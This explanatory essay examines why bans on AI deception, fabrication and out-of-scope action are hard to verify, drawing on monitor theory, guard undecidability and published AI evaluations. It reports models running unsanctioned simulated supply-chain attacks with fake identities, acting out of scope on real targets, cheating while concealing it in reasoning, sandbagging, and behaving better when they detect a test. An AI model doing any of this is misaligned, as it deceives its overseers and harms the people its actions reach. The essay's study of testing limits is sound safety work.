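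A monitor can observe only what a program has done so far in the current run, not what it will do next or would have done with different inputs. Schneider concluded that the rule must therefore apply to each run separately. A violation must also remain a violation whatever happens later, since otherwise the monitor might halt a program that was about to correct it. Finally, every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps, so that the monitor can halt the program at that point. Only safety properties meet all three conditions, so a monitor of this kind can enforce nothing else.

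A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce every safety property. One example is the rule that no user shall wait more than ten seconds for a shared printer. A tester with a stopwatch can identify a violation, but the monitor can't prevent one by halting the program, because time keeps passing while the user waits. If the rule instead limits the wait to a number of program steps, halting works, though the user still doesn't get the printer. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refined Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

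Schneider's result also requires that the monitor can stop the program, that the program cannot tamper with the monitor, and that the monitor sees every relevant step. Someone has to define "send" so that it covers every way of sending a message, and Schneider warned that some of these may be buried deep in the system. A monitor on the silent radio could block voice and data but miss a maintenance routine that broadcasts the radio's position every hour.

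### Leaks that no single run reveals

Unlike the rule against sending messages after reading files, "shall not leak a secret" isn't a safety property. Suppose a program receives a secret bit and prints one bit that anyone can read. A tester sets the secret to 1 and the program prints 1. Any of three programs could have produced that run.

| Program | Prints when the secret is 0 | Prints when the secret is 1 | Leaks the secret |
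|---|---|---|---|
| Always prints 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Copies the secret | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | No |

The tester can't tell from this run whether the program leaks, because that depends on what the program would have printed if the secret had been 0. A monitor with access only to inputs and outputs has the same problem.

Security researchers call the requirement noninterference. In its original form, the commands of users with high clearances must have no effect on what users with low clearances observe. For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, with x as the public input and h and h′ as any two secrets, the requirement amounts to

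output(x, h) = output(x, h′)

Two runs that differ only in the secret are enough to show that a program violates a requirement not to leak it, if their public outputs differ. Confirming by testing that the program meets the requirement would mean trying every public input with every secret, and a 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If the program makes random choices, two different outputs don't prove a leak, so the tester has to compare how often each output occurs with each secret.

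*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such requirements. An ordinary property classifies individual runs as acceptable or unacceptable, while a hyperproperty classifies whole systems, each represented by the set of all its possible runs. Examples include noninterference and a limit on the average response time over all runs, which one slow run doesn't violate by itself. Every information-flow security rule the paper examines is a hyperproperty.

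An engineer who changes a design by removing some of the system's possible runs can break a rule against leaks. The same change can never break a safety property, because the remaining runs were already acceptable. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may print 0, 1 or the secret bit. It can print either value whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the rule that the possible outputs shall not depend on the secret. If a programmer removes the options of printing a fixed 0 or 1, the system always prints the secret.

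Even the original system is less safe than that rule suggests. If it chooses among its three options with equal probability, its output matches the secret two-thirds of the time, and an observer who sees many outputs can work out the secret. The rule covers which outputs are possible but not how likely they are, so a valid proof of compliance would not reveal this leak. Some other definitions of noninterference don't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

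Engineers can prove that a system meets some of these requirements. One approach treats two copies of a program, with different secrets, as a single program and shows that their public outputs can never differ. This turns a comparison between runs into an ordinary safety property of the combined program. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) proposed logics that can describe several runs at once, and built a prototype tool that automatically checks some requirements written in one of them.

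Engineers can also substitute a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce. A program that sends nothing after reading a secret file can't leak the file in a message, but it also can't send a harmless reply. Schneider pointed out that monitors described as preventing leaks work this way. An extreme version of such a rule forbids the program to do anything.

### Securing the silent radio

The same approach works for prohibitions that don't involve secrets or attackers. For "shall not transmit on silent", engineers would start by defining transmission precisely enough to cover automatic acknowledgements and position broadcasts as well as speech. They can't prove or enforce the prohibition unless they can describe the forbidden behavior in terms of something a component can detect.

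They would then route every signal to the antenna through one small component that blocks it when the switch is set to silent. Saltzer and Kaashoek call the parts that a system's security depends on its trusted computing base, and advise designers to keep them few and isolate them from the rest. Independent reviewers can check a component of a few hundred lines of code much more thoroughly than the whole radio, including whether the finished device matches the design.

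Finally, the engineers would write down the assumptions in their argument, for example that nobody has opened the case. HACMS could reasonably exclude physical access because its researchers were concerned with remote attacks, which can hit many vehicles at once. An army that expects the enemy to capture some of its radios can't, so it has to require seals, locks or a way to disable a lost radio.

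## Why are bans on deception and fabrication so hard to verify?

Engineers can support "shall not transmit on silent" because a small component can detect a transmission and block it. Buyers of AI systems also want to forbid behavior that no component can detect so easily. Suppose an army buys a language model to manage the maintenance records of its trucks. The system reads inspection records, writes reports for officers and orders spare parts, and its contract contains three prohibitions:

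- The system shall not fabricate, which means presenting invented content, such as an inspection that never took place, as real.
- The system shall not deceive, which means causing a false belief by saying or showing what the system itself represents as false.
- The system shall not act outside its authorized scope, for example by ordering from a supplier that the army hasn't approved.

All three are open-ended, but a tester can get much further with some of them than with others.

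| Question | Fabrication | Deception | Acting outside scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the conditions limited? | No, any request may lead to an invented answer | No, any conversation may lead to a lie | Partly, because the system can act only through the tools it has |
| Can one output show a violation? | Yes, if the tester has a record to compare it with | Rarely, because the output may be an honest mistake | Yes, one logged action is enough |
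| Is there a test oracle? | Yes, where the records are complete | Only an indirect one | Yes, if the contract lists what is allowed |
| Could the behavior depend on a trigger that testers don't know? | Yes, though some triggers, such as a missing record, are easy to guess | Yes, and the trigger may be a sign that nobody is checking | Yes, for example a task too hard to finish by permitted means |

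### Actions outside the scope

An out-of-scope action leaves a record. If the truck system orders from an unapproved supplier, the order appears in the purchasing log, and a clerk with the list of approved suppliers can confirm the violation from that single entry.

Testers need a list of prohibited actions to identify violations. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, had OpenAI models attack a simulated company network. AISI gave the models a goal and no other instructions. A mistake in a router's settings let them reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. Because no rule prohibited that route, the models did not commit a violation by using it.

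In another test the models did have limits, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke them. AISI published the result on September 28, 2026, as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. All the targets were simulated, and the test ran without the filters that normally block such activity.

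Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. This weakens any argument by a contractor that the instructions were unclear. One such run is enough to show that the system AISI tested doesn't always obey the prohibition. It doesn't show how often the system would break the prohibition in use, because the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. AISI considers it "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation.

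Other models have already gone out of scope on real targets. In an evaluation that began in July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. OpenAI reports that the prompt identified the networks that were in scope and named several systems that weren't. AISI found 19 out-of-scope events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. AISI described the incident as sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organizations.

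OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published account of the model's tests and risks, ranks Astra and Sol the other way round. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a shortcut in the surrounding test equipment. A well-behaved model should leave the shortcut alone.

| Behavior | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed an out-of-scope supply chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
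| Attacked the planted shortcut | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning, such as an access error | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automated safety reviewer | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |

A buyer who had seen only OpenAI's results would have concluded that Astra stayed within its scope far better than Sol did. Part of the reversal in AISI's results may come from skill, because AISI's percentages count completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. The rest presumably comes from the conditions each tester chose. OpenAI warns that finding no attacks on the planted shortcut doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. The upper confidence bound on the attack rate is also above zero even after a clean test.

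A bad result can be enough to stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* attributes the decision to concern that existing protections might not be enough for later models. Either way, OpenAI could withhold the model without knowing how often it would break the rule in use. Releasing a successor takes much more evidence. By December, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers can use failures in one version to decide where to look in the next, but they can't assume that clean results will carry over.

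### Invented records

Fabrication is also fairly easy to catch when there is something to check against. If a report cites an inspection on March 3, a clerk can look for it in the records. One invented inspection shows that the system broke the prohibition, and a tester who checks thousands of citations can put an upper bound on how often the system fabricates. But this check depends on records that are complete and open to the clerk. A real inspection may be missing because a mechanic forgot to enter it, and the clerk may not be allowed to look up a secret source.

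Published measurements often come from cases that developers chose for their difficulty. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on past ChatGPT conversations in which users reported an error. It measures how often a new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the reported one. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use, so a buyer can use them to compare models but not to check whether a model meets a tolerated rate of one in 1,000.

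Checking outputs by hand is slow, so evaluators usually have another program do it, but that program can report many violations that didn't happen. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) generated 1,836 reworded versions of 97 prompts from a standard set of harmful requests, then gave the originals and the reworded versions to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but appeared to comply with a reworded one. People checked all 312 and confirmed only 19. In the others, the rewording had changed what was being requested, or the model hadn't complied.

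Two models each answered 1,836 prompts, producing 3,672 responses. The classifiers flagged about 8.5% of these as violations, but people confirmed only about 0.5%. The true rate may be higher than 0.5%, because people checked only the flagged responses. These were tests of refusal, but a program that scans reports for invented inspections would have the same problem. If it flagged 312 citations and 19 were fabricated, someone would have to look up all 312 to identify the 19.

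### The same false sentence

Deception is harder to test because the evidence isn't all in the output. Suppose the records show that truck 12 failed its brake inspection, and the system reports that it passed. The report would read the same whether the system misread the record, which would be an error, or represents the brakes as having failed and reports otherwise, which would be a lie.

To tell a lie from a mistake, a tester needs independent evidence of what the system represents as true. The MASK benchmark, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, gets this evidence by first asking the model neutral questions that give it no reason to lie. Testers then pressure the model to make a false statement and compare that statement with its neutral answers. MASK measures accuracy by whether the neutral answer is correct, and honesty by whether the statement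 under pressure agrees with it.

For truck 12, the pressure might come from an officer who badly wants the truck on the road:

| Answer to a neutral question | Report to the officer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Failed | Accurate and honest |
| Passed | Passed | Honest error |
| Failed | Passed | Lie |
| Passed | Failed | True report that contradicts the system's own answer |

The second and third rows contain the same false report, and only the neutral answer distinguishes them. Anyone comparing reports with records would miss the problem in the fourth row, because the report is correct. That row still shows that the system will say something it represents as false, which should worry the buyer.

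This method is sensible, but it assumes that the neutral answer is sincere. A system that gives the same false answer in both settings will look honestly mistaken. A model may also give different answers to the neutral question across attempts. If six out of ten answers are "failed", the model may not represent the state of the brakes clearly enough for a false answer to count as either a lie or an error. As with testing for leaks of a secret, the tester learns more from comparing runs than from any single run.

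OpenAI takes a different approach in two of its tests, where the relevant facts are in the model's own working session. In one, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test measures how often the final message fails to mention this. Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. In the other, OpenAI looks for misleading claims at the end of coding tasks, such as a report that the model ran a check it never ran. Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra. Outdated knowledge can't explain why a model doesn't mention the unavailable search tool, though carelessness could. The ratios also don't show how often either model misleads anyone. A fourfold improvement could mean a drop from 40% to 10%, or from 0.4% to 0.1%. Since OpenAI chose tasks likely to draw out dishonesty, even the percentages wouldn't apply directly to ordinary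 use.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can read it. If the reasoning contains "the brakes failed, but I'll report a pass", one run may be enough to show deception. The absence of such a statement is weaker evidence that the model is honest. In its hacking evaluations, AISI studied cheating, which it defines as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules to reach a goal by a shortcut. Every model it tested for this tried to cheat. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and didn't reliably admit it when asked.

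OpenAI likewise found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, the model could do so without being detected. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But OpenAI assigned those flags by judging the model's reasoning, so some of the decline may reflect reasoning that reveals less.

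### What a perfect filter would need

If testing can't show whether a model obeys a ban, the buyer could try to filter its outputs instead. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) worked out when such a filter, which they call a guard, can be perfect. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A guard can trivially meet the first condition by blocking everything, or the second by passing everything.

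If the model can produce any finite string of text, given the right prompt and random choices, then a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if an algorithm can take any string and correctly determine, in finite time, whether the policy forbids it.

If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, anyone with a perfect guard could decide whether any string w complies with the policy. They would search through prompts and random choices until they found a pair that makes the model output w, then submit w and that prompt to the guard. If the policy is undecidable, every guard misjudges infinitely many strings. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could make it perfect by adding a list of corrections.

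Whether a policy is decidable depends on how it is written. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable. A policy that forbids all false sentences of arithmetic and no true ones is undecidable, which follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A ban on writing programs that take some harmful action when run is also undecidable. A program could start with a calculation and take the action only if the calculation finishes, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether a calculation will finish.

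For the truck system, "shall not state anything false" is therefore undecidable if it has to cover all of arithmetic. A program can check "shall not cite an inspection number that isn't in the database" by looking the number up, because the database is finite. This rule covers much less than a ban on fabrication, since the system can still cite a real inspection and invent its findings.

Amer and colleagues point out that someone must specify the forbidden property before anyone can prove that deception is undecidable, and they don't claim to have proved it. Their model treats a policy as a fixed set of strings, but a ban on deception doesn't define such a set. The output "Truck 12 passed" would be forbidden if the system represents the brakes as having failed, but permitted if the system is honestly mistaken. A guard that receives only the prompt and the output cannot distinguish the two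 cases.

It would be easy to read too much into the theorem. Real models stop at some maximum length, so they can't produce every string. The set of forbidden outputs is then finite, and a perfect guard exists in principle, although no general procedure can construct it from the length limit. The theorem also counts mistakes without saying how often they would occur. Amer and colleagues show that no minimum average error follows. For any distribution of outputs and any small number δ, there is a finite set U of outputs such that

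P(U) > 1 − δ

A guard can pass the permitted members of U and block every other string. It then lets nothing forbidden through and blocks a permitted output with probability less than δ, so even a guard that is wrong about infinitely many strings may rarely make a mistake in practice. Building this guard still requires sorting the members of U correctly into permitted and forbidden, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do that for every such set.

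An adversary can make a guard fail more often by searching for its mistakes. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and half of the attackers' attempts get a forbidden output past the guard, attackers alone produce one forbidden output in every 2,000 uses, however accurate the guard is on ordinary requests. Blocking more outputs isn't automatically safer, because a guard that stops every report it can't confirm might stop a true warning about a cracked axle.

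Amer and colleagues prove a similar theorem for monitors that can halt a running program. A perfect monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden action sequences is decidable. This fits Schneider's earlier result that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A perfect monitor is possible if the rule names particular actions and the monitor can see and stop every action, even though no guard could tell from a program's text whether it would ever take the forbidden ones.

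The army could therefore enforce "shall not order from an unapproved supplier" exactly, by checking each order against the list, but it couldn't enforce "shall not send a false report" that way. Sending a report is permitted and the harm lies in its content, so a monitor would have to judge the text before releasing it, which is the same problem the guard has. Creating an account or posting a comment, as in Astra's simulated attacks, may also be harmless, so it would be hard for a monitor to identify an attack by judging the content of each comment. A monitor that blocked every connection to an address outside the permitted list would not have to judge content.

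### Two systems that pass the same tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, raises a broader doubt. An aligned system behaves as people want in every situation, while a merely compliant one does so only under test conditions. He argues that a finite set of behavioral tests can't tell them apart. His theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester observes behavior in only a finite set of situations.
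- The system can vary its behavior according to cues that are correlated with being tested.
- At least two possible systems behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere.

Therefore, no test result can distinguish those two systems. The proof is short because the third assumption nearly contains the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro says he doesn't intend it as a universal impossibility result.

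The theorem shows that another explanation fits the test results, but not that this explanation is likely. A steel beam that has held every test load could still be one that fails on Tuesdays, but engineers can dismiss this possibility because nothing in steel responds to the day of the week. Such possibilities are harder to dismiss for a language model, because it takes in a great deal of information about its situation and may have learned to respond to any of it.

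Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far the two kinds of behavior can diverge. Let I be the amount of information that the available cues give the system about whether it is in a test. I is 0 if they reveal nothing and about 0.69 if they reveal everything. Let V be the largest possible difference between the probability of any kind of behavior in tests and its probability in use. Then

V ≤ √(2I)

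If the cues reveal nothing, the system has to behave the same way in testing and in use. But even when I is 0.005, under 1% of its maximum, V can be as high as 10 percentage points. To guarantee that V is no more than 0.1 percentage points, the tester would have to reduce I to 0.0000005. More realistic tests therefore help, but the formula gives little assurance to a buyer concerned with rare violations unless the tests are almost indistinguishable from use.

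He illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. One version of the agent always avoids the lava. Another takes a safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Each version ran 100,000 times under each set of conditions.

| Version | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
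|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava when it detects guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The test results are practically identical, but a single test without guardrails would very probably have exposed the second version. Since guardrails are missing from about half the layouts in use, the second version must fail in roughly 97% of those. The example therefore supports only the conclusion that tests can't reveal such a difference if the tester never varies the cue that matters.

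A tester may not know which cue a language model uses to tell evaluation from deployment. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to output the label "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced deployment. On new prompts that kept the original wording of the announcements, the model gave the right label every time. He then reworded the announcements in 2,880 cases, half for evaluation and half for deployment. The model gave the right label in 15.9% of these cases and neither label in about two-thirds.

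Only one of the 1,440 cases that announced deployment in new words produced "comply". A tester who knew exactly what kind of trigger to look for but had to guess its wording would almost certainly have missed the second mode. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such behavior, and that a search for the trigger can come very close and still find nothing. It doesn't show how common the behavior is in systems that developers sell, because Santos-Grueiro trained the model to behave this way and its outputs were only labels.

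### Are most dispositions unverifiable?

Buyers want to know about a system's disposition, which is its tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions have not yet arisen. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. One could conclude from arguments like Santos-Grueiro's that most of the dispositions that matter for alignment are negatives that can't be verified, such as never deceiving, never exceeding a limit and never sabotaging a task.

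Testing alone cannot prove that a system will never violate an open-ended ban on deception or fabrication. The same is true of a ban on a radio transmitting when set to silent, but engineers can verify that one from the radio's design. Language models are harder to verify because nobody can yet point to the part of their design that rules out lying.

"Most" is harder to defend, because nobody has a list of the relevant dispositions to count. The closest thing to one is the study by Moshood and colleagues, who also reviewed the safety claims that two developers' system cards made about the topics they tested. Of 56 claims, they judged that 29 could be tested by prompting the model. Most of the other 27 concerned internal behavior or evaluations that an outsider couldn't repeat. Their benchmark contained suitable prompts for 17 of the 29. This suggests that about half of the relevant dispositions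 are open to outside testing, but developers choose which claims to publish, so this is hardly a fair sample. A testable claim isn't necessarily verifiable either. Moshood and colleagues found counterexamples to six of the nine claims for which refusal was the right thing to check, and they didn't treat the other three as verified.

Many of these prohibitions can be bounded as rates, which is the best reply to the pessimistic claim. Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. This works well for invented inspections, because a clerk can check each citation. It works less well for deception, because a tester who can't recognize most lies can't usefully limit their rate. A rate measured in ordinary use also won't hold if the system lies only when a particular trigger appears.

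A second reply is to restate the prohibition as a positive requirement. "Shall report uncertainty" is easier to score than "shall not mislead". The army could require that 90% of the statements the system marks as 90% certain turn out to be correct. With 1,000 such statements, testers could measure that to within about two percentage points. But the requirement allows 100 of the 1,000 to be wrong, and the test would not reveal whether ten of those were deliberate lies.

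OpenAI's workplace tests give some idea of how much a positive rule can achieve. After the company gave its models a policy stating when they must pause and get the user's approval, unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Because the tests were deliberately difficult, the improvement, which was large for Sol, matters more than the percentages themselves. Still, a system can follow such a rule and break the prohibition behind it. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment and sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester checking "shall ask before acting" would have marked those runs as passes.

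The truck contract could also replace the ban on deception with a narrower rule that the system shall not report a check as done unless the log shows that it was. A program can compare the report with the log, and nobody has to decide whether a false report was an error or a lie. That distinction makes no difference to the driver of a truck with bad brakes, but it matters to a buyer who wants to predict what the system will do elsewhere. A system that misreads one record in 500 will probably continue at about that rate as long as the records stay similar. But if a system misreports only when it detects that nobody will compare the report with the log, the rate measured during testing is a poor predictor of what will happen in the field.

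## What does a clean test show if the AI system can recognize it?

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emission controls on only during the test, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a summary by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The cars met the standard for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving. The US case covered about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016.

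Every clean test relies on the assumption that the system will behave in use as it does in the test. Volkswagen's engineers designed cars to violate that assumption, so the cars would have passed the laboratory test for nitrogen oxides however many times it was repeated. The limit should have been easy to verify, because it is a bounded prohibition and an instrument can measure the gas.

Measurements outside the laboratory exposed Volkswagen's software. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, West Virginia University researchers and the International Council on Clean Transportation produced an analysis in 2014 that cast doubt on the cars' emissions on the road. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would also screen for such software in its compliance checks.

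Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that detected emissions tests and decide what it would change during them. A language model may learn to recognize tests, and to respond to them differently, without anyone intending it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness."

### How often models recognize tests

The most direct way to find out whether a model can recognize a test is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, then asked questions such as whether somebody would use the output or only score it. Its main measure is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better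 than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

A model that can tell test records from real ones when asked may never consider whether it is being tested during ordinary work. Other evaluators therefore read a model's reasoning for unprompted remarks about being in a test. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, did this for GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI reports that Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting (compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5) and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Such remarks can also become more common during training. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

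Counting how often a system says it is being tested probably misses much of its recognition. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activations of six open models. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction. They then scored other prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction. In every model, the scores from at least one layer separated test prompts from real ones clearly better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and the internal score barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign.

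Anthropic found a similar gap in Claude Mythos Preview. hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, summarizes its results turn by turn: 6.5% of turns showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both. The text therefore revealed about one in seven of the turns with clear signs of awareness. (Another 9.4% were ambiguous.)

### What is left of 3,000 clean runs

Suppose the army runs its truck maintenance system 3,000 times and finds no fabricated inspections. If every run is informative, the upper confidence bound is 0.1%. Now suppose the system recognized 90% of the runs as tests, and that its behavior in those runs reveals nothing about its behavior in use. Only 300 informative runs remain, and the bound rises to 1%. With n runs and a recognized share r, the bound is approximately

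3 / (n(1 − r))

| Share of 3,000 runs recognized | Informative runs | Violation rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% |

If the system recognized 90% of the runs as tests, the army would need 30,000 runs to get back to 0.1%. No number of runs would be enough if the system recognized all of them.

A testing program could tolerate losing half its runs, since that only doubles the bound. But testers seldom know r, the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test. If they count only the runs in which the model mentions a test, they may estimate r at 50% when it is really 99%. The unrecognized runs may also not represent real use, for example because they happen to be the simplest tasks.

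The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because a model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would in use. In that case all 3,000 runs count and the bound stays at 0.1%. The evidence on whether recognition changes behavior is mixed.

### Does recognition change behavior?

Some studies find that recognizing a test has little effect on a model's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Another study it cites found that recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, so a model can be good at one and poor at another.

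Testers can check whether awareness of a test changes a system's behavior by running the same scenario with and without a statement that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment of this kind, which peralice calls very tentative, using a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding the statement reduced Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%, but it reduced the rate for its successor, Fable 5.2, from 34% to 7%.

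A small difference in such an experiment doesn't prove that recognition has no effect, because the model may have recognized the test without the statement. If it already does so in 80% of runs, the statement can change behavior only in the other 20%. A true effect of 30 percentage points would then show up as

0.2 × 30 = 6 points

which a small experiment could easily miss. Fable 5.1 may be indifferent to tests, or it may have seen through this one from the start.

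Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a larger study of a related cue, in which researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that favored one of two choices. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. Like the shortcut experiment, this study tested models that were told about oversight. Models that infer it from hints may be affected less.

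Anthropic suppressed the activations associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. According to results quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more likely to cooperate with harmful instructions, while most other behavior changed little. Ordinary tests may therefore make the model look somewhat safer than it is. But evaluation awareness may also be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case a real attacker would trigger it too.

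Anthropic's later measurements show more about how often recognition matters than about how it changes behavior. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair because a buyer can't correct a violation rate without knowing the direction of the error.

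An AI system can also behave worse in a test than in real use, the opposite of what Volkswagen's cars did. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how two researchers, Hsu and Arnesen, studied OpenAI's test of whether models respect warnings. They compared six models' results on the test with the models' behavior in similar situations in anonymized records of real coding work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

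Success depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the task, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases matched real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Still, a tester can't assume that models will always behave worse in real use than in the test.

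Models can also mistake real use for a test. In the real coding records, they mentioned being in an evaluation in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases. OpenAI relays AISI's warning that, in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope. A model that is careless in simulations because nothing there has consequences would be dangerous if it mistook a real weapon for a simulated one.

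### Hidden abilities and suspicious improvement

Inability would be excellent evidence that a prohibition holds, because a system that can't break into a network never will. A program that relies on this evidence needs to know that the system isn't sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Although one success proves the ability, a failure may be genuine or staged, and OpenAI concedes that it would be hard to tell which from a model's actions alone. Astra's ability to sandbag undetected when told to doesn't show that it sandbags unprompted.

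Cheating in a test also makes ability harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which Sol cheated.

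| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for testing whether the model follows the rules, but it may leave out much of the answer for a buyer who wants to know what the model could do to a network.

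METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported Sol's open misbehavior, since this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to evade detection.

A small calculation shows how a clean result can justify that worry. Suppose that before testing, an assessor gives a model a 60% chance of obeying a rule everywhere, a 10% chance of obeying it only in tests and a 30% chance of breaking it openly. A long clean test rules out the last possibility. The chance that the model obeys everywhere rises to

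0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 86%

and the chance that it obeys only in tests rises from 10% to 14%. The test is still worth running, because it has removed the most likely way for the model to fail. But more clean runs of the same kind will never bring the 14% down.

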